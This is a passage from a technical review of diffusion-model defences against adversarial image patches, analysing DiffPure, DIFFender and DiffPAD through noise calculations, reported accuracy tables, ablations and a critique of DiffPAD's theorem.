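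A ratio well above 1 means the noisy image still contains clear evidence of the feature, and a ratio well below 1 means the noise hides it. In the table, every feature except the faint pixel has a contrast of 1, which is half the range of the −1 to 1 scale.

| Noise level t* | One pixel changed by 8/255 | One pixel, contrast 1 | 4 × 4 square | 16 × 16 square | Whole patch, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
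| 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 31 | 123 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 13 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The ratio falls to 1 at a noise level of about 0.015 for the faint pixel and about 0.74 for the 16 × 16 square. DiffPure's setting of 0.15 is about ten times the level that hides the faint pixel, but far below the level that hides the square.

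More noise would hide the square, but it would also hide much of the object, because the same signal-to-noise formula applies to both. Suppose a classifier tells two breeds of dog apart by a marking 8 pixels wide with a contrast of 0.3, or 38 brightness levels. The marking's signal-to-noise ratio is 4.6 at a noise level of 0.15. At a noise level of 0.5 the ratio falls to 0.7 and the marking has almost vanished, while the square in the patch still has a ratio of 4.7. The attacker can choose large shapes and strong contrast, but the defender has to preserve whatever features the object has.

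The conflict is milder if the classifier relies only on large features. Nie and colleagues' glasses classifier, for example, still worked at a noise level of 0.5. Even at that level, the calculation suggests that coarse shapes in a patch would remain visible in the noisy image.

The formula also fits DiffPure's weakness against colour changes, because a change over a wide area is a feature with a very large L.

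### Limits of the calculation

The ratio measures how much evidence of a feature remains in the noisy image. In the second stage of purification, the diffusion model removes the noise and could still change or delete a feature that is clearly present. The model was trained on ordinary photographs, so it may replace a strange pattern with something more natural. This is more likely at high noise levels, where less evidence remains to constrain the result.

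Comparing one faint pixel with a whole square can mislead, because a small perturbation covers the entire image. If the diffusion model had the exact pattern of raised and lowered pixels, it could combine the evidence from all 50,176 of them. At a noise level of 0.15, the ratio would then be 27, nearly as high as for the square. But a model trained on photographs is unlikely to have learned to detect one particular arrangement of tiny changes. It should preserve plain areas and clear outlines, because photographs contain them. Small perturbations therefore disappear partly because they are faint and partly because they do not resemble anything in the training pictures.

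Finely textured patches lie between these cases. A single pixel with a contrast of 1 has a ratio of 1.9 at a noise level of 0.15, so some of the texture may remain. At 0.3 the ratio is 0.8, and most of the texture is probably lost. If the patch works mainly through this fine detail, even moderate noise could disable it while leaving its coarse colours visible.

There is some evidence that real patches depend on detail. Fu and colleagues point out that compressing an image can make a classifier more robust to patches, and infer that patches are highly sensitive to changes in resolution. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so the inference is reasonable for patches made by attackers who did not expect compression. It is weaker for patches designed to be smooth from the start.

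Fu and colleagues describe patched images after DiffPure as blurred all over, but with the pattern of the patch still present. Their pictures agree with the calculation for coarse features. Kang and colleagues test this in more detail, with pictures of patches at several noise levels.

The exact ratios also depend on image size. Nie and colleagues' diffusion model for ImageNet works on 256 × 256 pixel images. Enlarging a 224 × 224 photograph to that size would increase each feature's width and ratio by 14%, for example raising a ratio of 31 to 35. This difference is too small to affect the argument.

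### How diffusion could sharpen a patch

Diffusion could also sharpen patches, though Khalili and colleagues suggest this only of super-resolution. In *SDEdit*, Meng, He and colleagues (2021) used almost the same procedure as DiffPure to turn a user's rough picture, painted in coloured strokes, into something like a photograph with the same layout. A brown smear may become a piece of furniture with edges, shading and a surface texture.

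Meng and colleagues found that adding more noise makes the pictures more realistic, measured by a statistical comparison with real photographs, but less faithful to the painting, measured by pixel-by-pixel distance. They recommend noise levels between 0.3 and 0.6 for reasonable paintings.

The signal-to-noise formula can explain this range. A stroke area of 16 × 16 pixels with a contrast of 1 has a ratio of 13 at a noise level of 0.3 and 2.6 at 0.6, which is enough for the model to keep it. For a single pixel of the same contrast, the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The noise therefore hides the painting's fine detail, and the model has to generate new detail that fits the coarse shapes. The comparison with DiffPure is fair because this range comes from experiments in which Meng and colleagues used the same type of noise process.

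Another use of SDEdit is even closer to a patch attack. Meng and colleagues also let users paste pieces of one picture onto another, and SDEdit blends them into the scene. The aim is to keep the added content and make it look natural. A defender who applies the same procedure to an image with an adversarial patch wants the added content to disappear, but the diffusion model gets no instruction to remove it.

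If a patch contains coarse shapes that resemble the attacker's chosen class, diffusion at a moderate noise level might therefore turn them into a more convincing example of it. It might equally turn them into something harmless, such as a poster or a patterned cloth, because the attacker's aim is not an input to the model. The result could differ between runs with different noise. At DiffPure's ImageNet setting of 0.15, diffusion replaces less detail, so this effect should be weaker than in the range that Meng and colleagues recommend.

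These are possible mechanisms, not measurements of what happens to adversarial patches. Wang et al. and Meng et al. aimed to make pictures look better, and their results on damaged photographs and paintings may not carry over to patterns that an attacker has optimised.

### How to measure sharpening

A direct test would measure the same patch's edge strength and wrong-class score before and after purification. Edge strength shows whether the patch looks sharper, and the wrong-class score shows whether it has become more effective. The wrong-class score is the raw number that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class before converting its scores to percentages. It is more useful than the percentage, which may already be close to 100 before purification, leaving little room to increase.

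The simplest measure of edge strength, the average difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, is a poor one because fine grain dominates it. In a patch of completely random values between 0 and 255, neighbours differ by 85 levels on average. In a chequerboard of 16 × 16 squares with a contrast of 128 levels, the average is only 6, because most neighbours lie within the same square. A purifier that removed the grain and gave the coarse shapes crisp outlines would therefore greatly lower the average, even though the patch might look sharper. A better test would track particular edges of the patch and record how many pixels each transition spans and how much the brightness changes.

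The baseline should be the patch in the input image, since the classifier would otherwise receive that version. Comparing the result with a copy of the patch shrunk and enlarged by plain interpolation would show how much the network contributes. Running the same test on squares cut from ordinary photographs would show whether the purifier sharpens patches more than other image content.

For the wrong-class score, the difficulty is that purification changes the whole image. The score could rise because the patch became stronger or because the object became harder to recognise. One way to separate these causes is to copy only the purified patch back into the clean photograph:

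x_test = (1 − A)·x + A·P(x_adv)

Here P is the purifier, and A is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, as before. Outside the patch, x_test is identical to the attacked image, so any change in the score comes from the patch region. But copying the patch back creates a new seam around it, so the researcher should also report the score for the complete purified image.

If the edges become crisper and the score rises, the purifier has strengthened the attack. If the edges become crisper but the score falls, the patch works less well despite looking sharper. If the edges soften and the score stays the same, the patch has survived without being sharpened. For diffusion, each image needs many runs with different random noise, because the patch may become much stronger in only a minority of runs, which an average could hide.

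## DIFFender: diffusion purification tested on patches

Kang and colleagues (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) first tried to remove adversarial patches with DiffPure, but it either left the patches in place or damaged the rest of the picture. They then developed DIFFender, a defence that uses a diffusion model to locate the patch and paint over it. In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) extended the work to infrared images and kept the ImageNet results unchanged.

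### The patch at four noise levels

Kang and colleagues ran DiffPure on patched images at noise levels of 0.15, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The patch remained after purification at 0.15 and 0.5. At 0.7 and 0.9, it no longer dominated the result, but the scene's overall structure had changed. They concluded that no single noise level can both remove a patch and preserve the image's content.

This matches the signal-to-noise calculation, because large, high-contrast shapes survive more noise than the finer features that identify an object. But pictures at four noise levels are not enough to support the conclusion. None covers the range between 0.5 and 0.7, and they show only whether the patch is visible, not whether the classifier still errs. A classifier with a few broad categories, like Nie and colleagues' glasses classifier, might also tolerate more noise. The pictures are no evidence of sharpening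 either, since the team describes the patch at the lower levels only as unpurified and does not measure its edges.

### DiffPure's accuracy under four attacks

The accuracy tests use 512 ImageNet photographs that the undefended classifier labels correctly. The two classifiers are Inception-V3, a convolutional network, which builds its features from small neighbouring regions, and Swin-S, a transformer, which learns which parts of the image to compare with one another. Each attack runs for 100 steps, and the patch covers 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph.

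AdvP and LaVAN are adaptive in these tests and use BPDA, while GDPA and RHDE are non-adaptive. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Inception-V3, no defence | Inception-V3, DiffPure | Swin-S, no defence | Swin-S, DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 65.2 | 100.0 | 74.6 |
| AdvP, adaptive | 0.0 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| LaVAN, adaptive | 8.2 | 15.2 | 3.5 | 26.2 |
| GDPA, non-adaptive | 64.8 | 67.6 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
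| RHDE, non-adaptive | 39.8 | 44.9 | 51.6 | 62.3 |

DiffPure recovers little accuracy against the two adaptive attacks. On Inception-V3 under LaVAN, it and JPEG compression both reach 15.2%. Because BPDA is a weak test of diffusion purifiers, these low scores are fairly firm evidence that DiffPure fails against these attacks.

DiffPure also makes the classifiers less accurate on unattacked images. Inception-V3 classifies all 512 photographs correctly without the defence but gets about a third of them wrong with it. Wei and colleagues do not give DiffPure's noise level in their experimental settings, so these scores cannot be matched to one of the four levels in the pictures, and it is unclear whether less noise would have worked better.

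DiffPure seems to remove almost all the harm from non-adaptive GDPA patches, but it also lowers clean accuracy, so the net effect is small, with a gain of 2.8 points on Inception-V3 and a loss of 0.4 on Swin-S. With DiffPure in place, both classifiers do slightly better on images with a GDPA patch than on images without one, so the remaining errors seem to come from the purifier. The small advantage for attacked images is probably chance, since a score near 65% on 512 images can easily vary by four points in either direction.

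RHDE lies in between. Without a defence, its stickers reduce Inception-V3's accuracy by 60.2 points. With DiffPure, accuracy on stickered images is 20.3 points below accuracy on clean ones. Part of this improvement may be only apparent, because purification may itself cause the model to misclassify the same difficult photographs that it would have misclassified with the sticker. Even so, the results for GDPA and RHDE do not fit the general claim that patches survive diffusion.

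The four attacks differ both in method and in what the attacker knows, so the table cannot show how much of DiffPure's failure under AdvP and LaVAN is due to adaptation.

### Using disagreement to find the patch

While testing noise levels, Kang and colleagues purified the same patched image several times at a level of about 0.5, using different random noise each time. The results were nearly the same outside the patch but clearly different inside it. The team calls this pattern of differences adversarial anomaly perception, although the model itself doesn't perceive an attack.

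This and the finding that the patch is still there at 0.5 can both be true if each run keeps the patch's coarse colours and shapes but fills in different detail. The noise at that level hides the fine texture, so the model has to generate it and can do so differently each time. The coarse features can still make the patch easy to recognise in every purified version.

This observation means that diffusion can help detect a patch without removing it. DiffPure fails if the patch remains in the purified image. A detector can compare the purified images and then discard them, so the patch can remain in all of them as long as the images differ where the patch is.

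*Diffbias*, a later defence, uses a related signal. It looks for denoising prediction errors that differ markedly from those on clean images, focusing on the steps where the difference matters most.

### How DIFFender builds the mask and fills it

DIFFender uses Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model that generates pictures from written prompts. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, in which each position stands for a small block of pixels. The defence has six steps:

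1. It adds random noise to the attacked image at a level of 0.5.
2. It predicts the clean image twice, once with a prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. Each prediction takes a single step instead of the usual long sequence, which makes it blurry but much faster.
3. It subtracts one prediction from the other at every position, and averages the differences over three repetitions.
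4. It marks every position where the average exceeds a threshold.
5. It smooths this map and widens the marked areas, so that the mask reaches slightly beyond the edges of the patch.
6. It fills the masked area by inpainting, using the full sequence of denoising steps and a second prompt, such as "clean".

As a formula, steps 3 and 4 are

M̂ = Binarize( (1/m) · Σ |x_a − x_b| ),  m = 3

Here x_a and x_b are the two predictions, and Binarize sets each value to 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Wei and colleagues leave the absolute value out of their printed formula, but they explain in the text that they sum the absolute differences over the channels of the latent. Without the absolute value, positive and negative differences would partly cancel in the average.

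Inpainting is the slow part of DIFFender. Wei and colleagues suggest running it only when the detector finds a patch, since most images in ordinary use contain none. They estimate that this makes DIFFender several times faster than DiffPure, which has to denoise every image in full.

A text-guided model converts each word in a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. The defender can adjust those numbers directly to suit the task, without finding words that match them. DIFFender learns 16 vectors for each of its two prompts from eight images attacked with AdvP, and leaves the diffusion model unchanged. Fu and colleagues later built a diffusion defence that needs neither prompts nor tuning.

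Tuning minimises the sum of three losses. One compares the estimated mask M̂ with the true patch region M:

L_CE = −Σ M_i · log(M̂_i)

M_i is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, so only patch pixels count towards this sum. It penalises a mask that misses part of the patch, but not one that covers too much; a mask over the entire image would have a loss of zero. The other two losses discourage oversized masks by comparing the repaired image with the clean original, one pixel by pixel and the other through the features of a neural network. Both tend to grow when the defence repaints areas outside the patch.

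### How much each step contributes

Kang and colleagues removed parts of DIFFender in turn. In the version without inpainting, they set the masked pixels to zero. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Inception-V3.

| Version of DIFFender | Clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompts | 89.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Prompts "adversarial" and "clean" | 87.3 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 47.8 |
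| Tuned without the mask loss | 91.8 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 72.3 | 49.2 |
| Tuned, blanking only | 86.3 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 48.0 |
| Complete | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

Finding the patch and blanking it out accounts for nearly all the accuracy recovered under AdvP. It raises accuracy from 0.0% to 84.0%, and inpainting adds another 4.3 points. On Swin-S, blanking alone gives 92.2% and the complete defence gives 94.5%.

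Inpainting adds 5.1 points on clean images, where no patch covers anything, and between 4.3 and 5.5 points under the four attacks. Because these gains are so similar, much of the benefit probably comes from restoring useful parts of a picture that the detector sometimes masks. Kang and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to the diffusion model's ability to reconstruct an important part of the object that a patch may cover.

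The wording of the prompts hardly matters. Replacing the empty prompts with "adversarial" and "clean" raises accuracy under AdvP by 1.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8. If both predictions used an empty prompt and the same noisy image, they would be identical, leaving no differences to threshold. The 76.4% accuracy with empty prompts therefore suggests that the two predictions start from different noise, and that disagreement caused by the noise alone is enough to locate most AdvP patches.

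Tuning helps more, but only with the mask loss. Without that loss, accuracy under AdvP is 76.2%, about the same as with empty prompts. The complete defence gains 11.9 points over empty prompts under AdvP, the attack used to make the eight training images, and 3.9 to 6.5 points under the other attacks. On Swin-S, the gains are more even, at 3.1 to 4.7 points, so the tuned prompts are not merely fitted to the look of AdvP patches.

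The contrast between 10.5% for DiffPure and 84.0% for blanking is strong evidence that a mask helps, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. DIFFender and DiffPure use different diffusion models, and the study didn't test DiffPure with a mask as the only change. DIFFender's threshold also has no usable gradient, so the attack on it needs a further approximation, called a straight-through estimator. This makes the attack less precise, so DIFFender's high scores are less certain than DiffPure's low ones.

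One result on Swin-S adds to this doubt. Accuracy with DIFFender is 94.5% under the adaptive AdvP attack and 93.8% on clean images, so the attack does not reduce accuracy. The defence may remove every patch, but a general-purpose attack with approximate gradients may also miss strategies available to an attacker who knows the defence, such as shifting the mask onto the object or keeping the differences inside the patch just below the threshold.

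SAC (Segment and Complete), another defence, detects patches and produces useful masks without a diffusion model. In the same tests on Inception-V3, it has 84.2% accuracy under AdvP and 65.2% under LaVAN, close to the figures for DIFFender with blanking only.

### Larger patches

The main tests use patches that cover 5% of the image, and DIFFender's prompts were tuned at that size. Kang and colleagues also varied the size of AdvP patches between 0.5% and 15%. These are the accuracies for Inception-V3, in per cent:

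| Patch size | No defence | SAC | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64.3 | 81.8 | 86.1 |
| 1% | 50.8 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 0.0 | 60.9 | 70.5 |
| 15% | 0.0 | 34.8 | 56.6 |

DIFFender's accuracy barely changes for patches covering up to 5% of the image, but drops by 17.8 points at 10%. Khalili and colleagues' 64 × 64 pixel patch covers 8.2%, so DIFFender's main reported accuracy of 88.3% is probably too high for a patch of that size.

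The decline has at least two possible causes. The detector may miss parts of larger patches because it was tuned on images without them. Or it may find them accurately, but the patch and mask cover too much of the object for the inpainting model to restore it or the classifier to recognize it. Scores for a perfect mask at each patch size would distinguish these causes, but the comparison doesn't include them.

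### Complexity, context and realistic stickers

Kang and colleagues suggest two likely reasons why patches stand out. An attacker's optimised pattern is usually far more intricate than the noise in a real photograph, while a realistic sticker may look ordinary but appear where such an object rarely does. In either case, a model trained on natural images would have little basis for a stable prediction. The team does not test the two explanations separately.

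Much of this disagreement could have a simpler cause. Noise hides fine detail everywhere in the image, so repeated predictions should also differ in places such as grass, fur and printed text, whether or not an attacker has altered them. The blanking test, which only sets the masked pixels to zero, gives some support for this. The classifier had labelled every image correctly beforehand, so a clean accuracy of 86.3% means that the mask covered something important in at least 13.7% of the unattacked photographs. For Swin-S, the corresponding minimum is 11.3%.

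A good test would be to paste natural texture, as detailed as an adversarial patch, into the same position and measure the disagreement there. If the disagreement were as large as for the patch, the attacker's optimisation would not be the cause of the unstable predictions. Moving the texture to a scene where it belongs would then show how much context matters.

Wei and colleagues also tested DIFFender against attacks on pedestrian detectors that use infrared images, where patches have much less texture. One attack, AIP, relies on the patch's shape and position rather than a complex pattern. Without a defence, it made the YOLOv3 detector miss its target in 84.4% of 128 images. DIFFender reduced this to 14.8%, which indirectly suggests that it can find patches without an intricate pattern.

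However, this was an adapted version of DIFFender. Wei and colleagues added two further losses and a prompt element learned from ten infrared images, then tuned the prompts on eight attacked images. The adapted version may therefore have learned what infrared patches look like. With the original version, AIP still succeeded in 47.7% of images, but the pedestrian detector also failed on 42.2% of images with no patch. Most of the errors probably occur because Stable Diffusion was trained on few infrared images.

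Realistic stickers are the hardest case for DIFFender on ordinary photographs. Under the RHDE sticker attack, an undefended Inception-V3 has 39.8% accuracy, and DIFFender raises this only to 53.5%. On Swin-S, it raises accuracy from 51.6% to 70.3%. Kang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the stickers' irregular shapes and natural appearance. This explanation is plausible, and it is a reason not to rely on context alone to expose a patch.

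Accuracy could be low even if the detector found the stickers. RHDE searches for the most harmful position, which may be over the part of the object that the classifier needs, and even a perfect mask cannot restore that part. Kang and colleagues do not report how accurately the masks match the stickers.

DIFFender scores best against RHDE of all the defences compared, but its lead is small. Local Gradient Smoothing, an older method that tones down areas with abrupt changes in brightness, reaches 49.6% on Inception-V3 and 69.1% on Swin-S, where it trails DIFFender by six photographs out of 512.

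### Faces and printed patches

Leaving most of the image unchanged helps a defence preserve accuracy in face recognition. Kang and colleagues tested FaceNet, a face recognition network, on a public dataset of face photographs. JPEG compression, which alters the whole image, reduced clean accuracy from 100% to 44.1%. DIFFender kept it at 100% without new tuning for faces. It also raised accuracy from 56.3% to 81.1% under the GDPA attack and from 42.8% to 60.7% under the RHDE attack. The comparison does not include DiffPure, so it doesn't show how much diffusion over the whole image would harm face recognition.

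Wei and colleagues also ran tests with physical stickers. They chose ten common kinds of object from ImageNet, computed the patches digitally and placed stickers on real objects in the same positions. The figures below are Inception-V3's accuracy, in per cent, on 256 video frames that it had classified correctly without an attack.

| Camera position | No defence | Jedi | DIFFender |
|---|---|---|---|
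| Facing the object | 28.9 | 61.7 | 80.9 |
| Turned sideways by 15° | 34.8 | 57.8 | 76.6 |
| Turned sideways by 30° | 41.8 | 66.4 | 77.7 |
| Tilted up or down by 15° | 36.7 | 63.3 | 75.4 |
| At varying distances | 35.9 | 62.1 | 73.8 |

The Jedi defence masks regions with unusually high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. DIFFender does better than Jedi from every camera position, and its accuracy changes little as the camera moves.

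The physical attack is weaker than the digital one, which reduced undefended accuracy to 0.0% under AdvP. Printing, lighting and viewing angle alter the pattern, and the undefended classifier regains some accuracy as the camera turns away. The 256 frames come from only ten kinds of object, so they are less varied than 256 separate photographs. These figures cover only meaningless optimised patterns. For realistic stickers on real objects, Wei and colleagues show example pictures but report no accuracy figures.

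In the infrared version of the test, people wore the patches. An attack called UAP hid the wearers from YOLOv3 in 76.6% of cases when they faced the camera, and DIFFender reduced this to 19.5%. At an angle of 30°, the attack succeeded less often without the defence, in 53.9% of cases, but DIFFender was also less effective, reducing this only to 28.9%.

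## DiffPAD: the same purifiers against attackers who do not know them

DiffPure's 10.5% accuracy under AdvP came from an attack that took the purifier into account. At the WACV computer vision conference in 2025, Fu and colleagues showed that DiffPure does far better when the attacker optimises the patch against the classifier alone. Their paper is mainly about DiffPAD, a defence that uses a diffusion model to locate a patch and then fill the region it covers, but they also tested DiffPure and JPEG compression.

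### Accuracy under non-adaptive attacks

In *Supplementary Materials for DiffPAD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues describe the test set as 1,000 ImageNet photographs covering every category. The AdvP and LaVAN attacks had 500 rounds to optimise each patch. The table gives accuracy in per cent. SAC and Jedi are patch detectors that do not use diffusion.

| Defence | ConvNeXt, clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA | Swin-V2, clean | AdvP | LaVAN | GDPA |
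|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 77.1 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 75.7 |
| JPEG | 77.3 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| DiffPure | 76.4 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| SAC | 80.6 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Jedi | 82.2 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 81.4 | 80.1 |

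DiffPure raises ConvNeXt's accuracy under AdvP from 4.7% to 74.3%, only 2.1 points below its accuracy on purified clean images. For Swin-V2, the gap is 1.2 points. Most of the remaining loss comes from purification, which lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.5 points for ConvNeXt and 6.5 points for Swin-V2. Under the weak GDPA attack, ConvNeXt is slightly less accurate with DiffPure than without it.

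JPEG compression does about as well as DiffPure, although it cannot find or repaint a patch. This fits the idea that non-adaptive patches depend on fine detail. JPEG does worse against small perturbations. On Inception-V3 under PGD, Fu and colleagues report 10.6% accuracy for JPEG and 64.6% for DiffPure. The patch and PGD results use different classifiers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a non-adaptive patch can be easier to disrupt than faint noise.

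Fu and colleagues write that the pattern DiffPure leaves behind confuses the classifier when its features mix with those of the real object. Their own accuracy figures suggest this seldom happens, since the patch lowers accuracy on purified images by only one or two points. In these tests, the patch mostly remains visible to a person after purification but rarely succeeds as an attack.

The result may not hold for larger patches. Fu and colleagues report patch sizes of 3%, 5% and 7% of the image for their localisation tests but give none for their accuracy tests. Their fidelity scores allow a rough estimate. Undefended images attacked with AdvP on ConvNeXt have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.25 decibels, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 490 on the 0–255 brightness scale. If patch pixels typically differ from the originals by 100 to 130 levels, the patch covers 3% to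 5% of the image. Khalili and colleagues' largest square covers 8.2%, and DiffPure might do worse against it.

### How DiffPAD finds and fills a patch

DIFFender looks for places where repeated predictions disagree. DiffPAD compares the input with a single restored version of it. Fu and colleagues considered it inefficient to rely on the randomness of diffusion alone, so they first damage the image by shrinking it, which makes the difference in the patch region larger. The defence works as follows:

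1. It shrinks the image by a factor of four in each direction with bicubic interpolation.
2. A diffusion model restores the full-size image, guided by the small one.
3. The defence subtracts the restored image from the input, pixel by pixel, to get the reconstruction error.
4. It sets a threshold from the mean squared error and counts the pixels above it. The count is its estimate of the patch's area.
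5. It slides a square window of that area across the error map and chooses the position containing the most pixels with an error above 9 levels.
6. It blanks out that square in the original image, and the same diffusion model fills the gap.

The model needs no text prompts and no further training. At every denoising step it predicts a clean image x̂₀, and a formula then corrects the prediction to agree with what the defence already knows. For inpainting, the correction is

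x̃₀ = (M·y + η·x̂₀) / (M + η)

Here y is the image with the square blanked out, M is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 inside the square, and η is a positive number that depends on the noise at that step. Inside the square, the formula reduces to x̂₀, so the model's prediction is unchanged. Outside it, the result is almost exactly y when η is small. With Fu and colleagues' settings, η is one millionth when image and noise have equal weight, so the known pixels barely change. For super-resolution, a longer formula similarly adjusts the prediction so that it agrees with the small image when shrunk.

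The threshold in step 4 is

τ = 0.066 · MSE + 14.90

where MSE is the mean squared error between the restored image and the input. An error of 300, for example, gives a threshold of about 35 brightness levels. Fu and colleagues chose the two constants by trying many combinations. They also leave an image alone when its error is below 62, on the assumption that it contains no patch.

DiffPAD sometimes marks a small square in a clean photograph, but the inpainted result looks almost identical to the original. Clean accuracy falls by only 1.6 points on ConvNeXt and 1.7 on Swin-V2.

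Fu and colleagues found that DiffPAD took 2.45 seconds to process a 256 × 256 pixel image, compared with 8.59 for DiffPure, 0.32 for Jedi and 0.27 for SAC. They acknowledge that this speed restricts DiffPAD's use in real time.

### A theorem about patch size

The threshold rule rests on the idea that a larger patch produces a larger reconstruction error. Fu and colleagues support it with a theorem adapted from the one in the DiffPure paper:

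‖x̂_a − x_c‖ ≤ ε·|A| + γ·C_ε + √(e^γ − 1)·C_ξ

The left side is the distance between the restored image x̂_a and the clean image x_c. On the right, |A| is the number of pixels in the patch and ε limits how much the patch changes them. The last two terms come from DiffPure's bound, with C_ε and C_ξ in place of C_s and C_δ, and γ is the total noise rate over the process. The patched image x_a is at most ε·|A| from the clean one, so the distance between x_a and x̂_a has the same bound with 2ε·|A| as its first term. Fu and colleagues conclude that this bound is linear in the area of the patch and model the threshold on it.

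But an upper bound that rises with the patch does not show that the error rises too. For example, a purifier that returned every image unchanged would satisfy the inequality with zero reconstruction error for any patch.

The theorem's linear growth with patch area doesn't follow from the geometry either. Distance here is the square root of a sum of squares, so changing |A| pixels by at most ε each moves the image by at most ε·√|A|, which grows with the patch's width instead of its area. For a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, this bound is 64ε, whereas the theorem's is 4,096ε.

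The remaining terms make the bound too large to rule out any output, if DiffPAD's diffusion model follows a widely used noise schedule. Lee and Kim (2023) describe this schedule in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. The noise rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, which gives a γ of 10.05. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, C_ξ is at least 627, so the last term of the bound is more than 95,000. Two images of that size, with values between −1 and 1, can be at most 887 apart.

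There is a simpler reason to expect a linear relation. If the restoration gets every patch pixel wrong by about the same amount, the total squared error is proportional to the number of patch pixels, so the mean squared error rises linearly with the patch area. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

Fu and colleagues made patches of 3%, 5% and 7% with AdvP and LaVAN on both classifiers, using 25 examples for each attack. For each example, they searched for the threshold that gave the best estimate of the patch's area. These thresholds lay close to a line when plotted against the mean squared error, which supports the formula for τ directly, independently of the theorem.

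They then measured how well the chosen square matched the real patch by dividing the area the two shared by the area they covered together, and averaged this percentage over the images.

| Patch size | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 82.3 | 83.3 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| 5% | 85.1 | 83.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| 7% | 83.4 | 83.4 | 86.5 | 86.7 |

A score of 85% is good but leaves some of the patch exposed. For a patch 50 pixels wide, a square of the right size would score 85% if it were about four pixels too far to one side, as would a square inside the patch that covered only 85% of it. The scores come from the same patch sizes, attacks and classifiers that Fu and colleagues used to examine the threshold rule, so they do not show how well DiffPAD works on a patch of 10% or 15%.

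These scores bear on Khalili and colleagues' claim because DiffPAD can find a patch only if shrinking and super-resolution change it more than its surroundings. The high scores therefore show that this form of super-resolution altered these patches. The change could still have been sharpening, since a crisper edge also counts as an error.

### DiffPAD without its mask

Fu and colleagues also tested the defence with parts removed. Without patch detection, DiffPAD only shrinks the image and restores it by diffusion, so this version directly tests super-resolution against patches without using a mask. Accuracy is again in per cent.

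| Version | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Shrinking and restoring only | 70.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| Patch found and blanked | 80.7 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Complete | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

Super-resolution without a mask recovers 66 points on ConvNeXt under AdvP, which would not have happened if large parts of the patch had kept their effect on the classifier.

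The result is still 13.2 points below ConvNeXt's accuracy on clean images without a defence. Fu and colleagues blame the blur that restoration leaves over the whole picture, and note that Swin-V2, which they consider less sensitive to fine detail, does 2.2 points better. They are probably right, but they do not report this version's accuracy on clean images. If that were also about 71%, the patch would have no effect left, whereas at 80% the patch would still be lowering accuracy by nine points.

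Blanking the patch raises accuracy by ten points, to 80.7%. Some of that gain, perhaps most of it, comes from leaving the rest of the photograph alone. With detection, the classifier receives the original photograph with one square missing, instead of the restored picture, which is blurred everywhere. Blanking the same square in the restored picture would have separated the effect of removing the patch from the effect of avoiding the blur.

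This gives a different reason for masking than *SuperPure* does. Rewriting a whole image lowers accuracy, so a mask that limits the repair to the region that needs it would be useful even if super-resolution disabled every patch.

Inpainting adds 0.9 to 2.1 points in three of the four columns and subtracts 0.7 in the fourth. Fu and colleagues suggest that a transformer such as Swin-V2 can use context from the rest of the picture when part of it is missing, while the gap affects a convolutional network more. The results fit this explanation, though a one-point difference amounts to ten photographs.

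### The same purifiers under adaptive attack

For their adaptive tests, Fu and colleagues switched to Inception-V3 and 512 photographs that it classifies correctly. The table's ConvNeXt columns repeat the non-adaptive results, and its Inception-V3 columns give the adaptive ones. DIFFender has no ConvNeXt entry because its code was not public.

| Defence | ConvNeXt, clean | ConvNeXt, AdvP | Inception-V3, clean | Inception-V3, adaptive AdvP | Inception-V3, adaptive LaVAN |
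|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 4.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| JPEG | 77.3 | 74.9 | 48.8 | 0.4 | 15.2 |
| DiffPure | 76.4 | 74.3 | 65.2 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| DIFFender | – | – | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 |
| DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.3 | 94.1 | 90.0 | 88.3 |

Only the last row of the adaptive results is new. Fu and colleagues copied the others from Kang and colleagues, so DiffPure's 10.5% appears in both papers but was measured only once.

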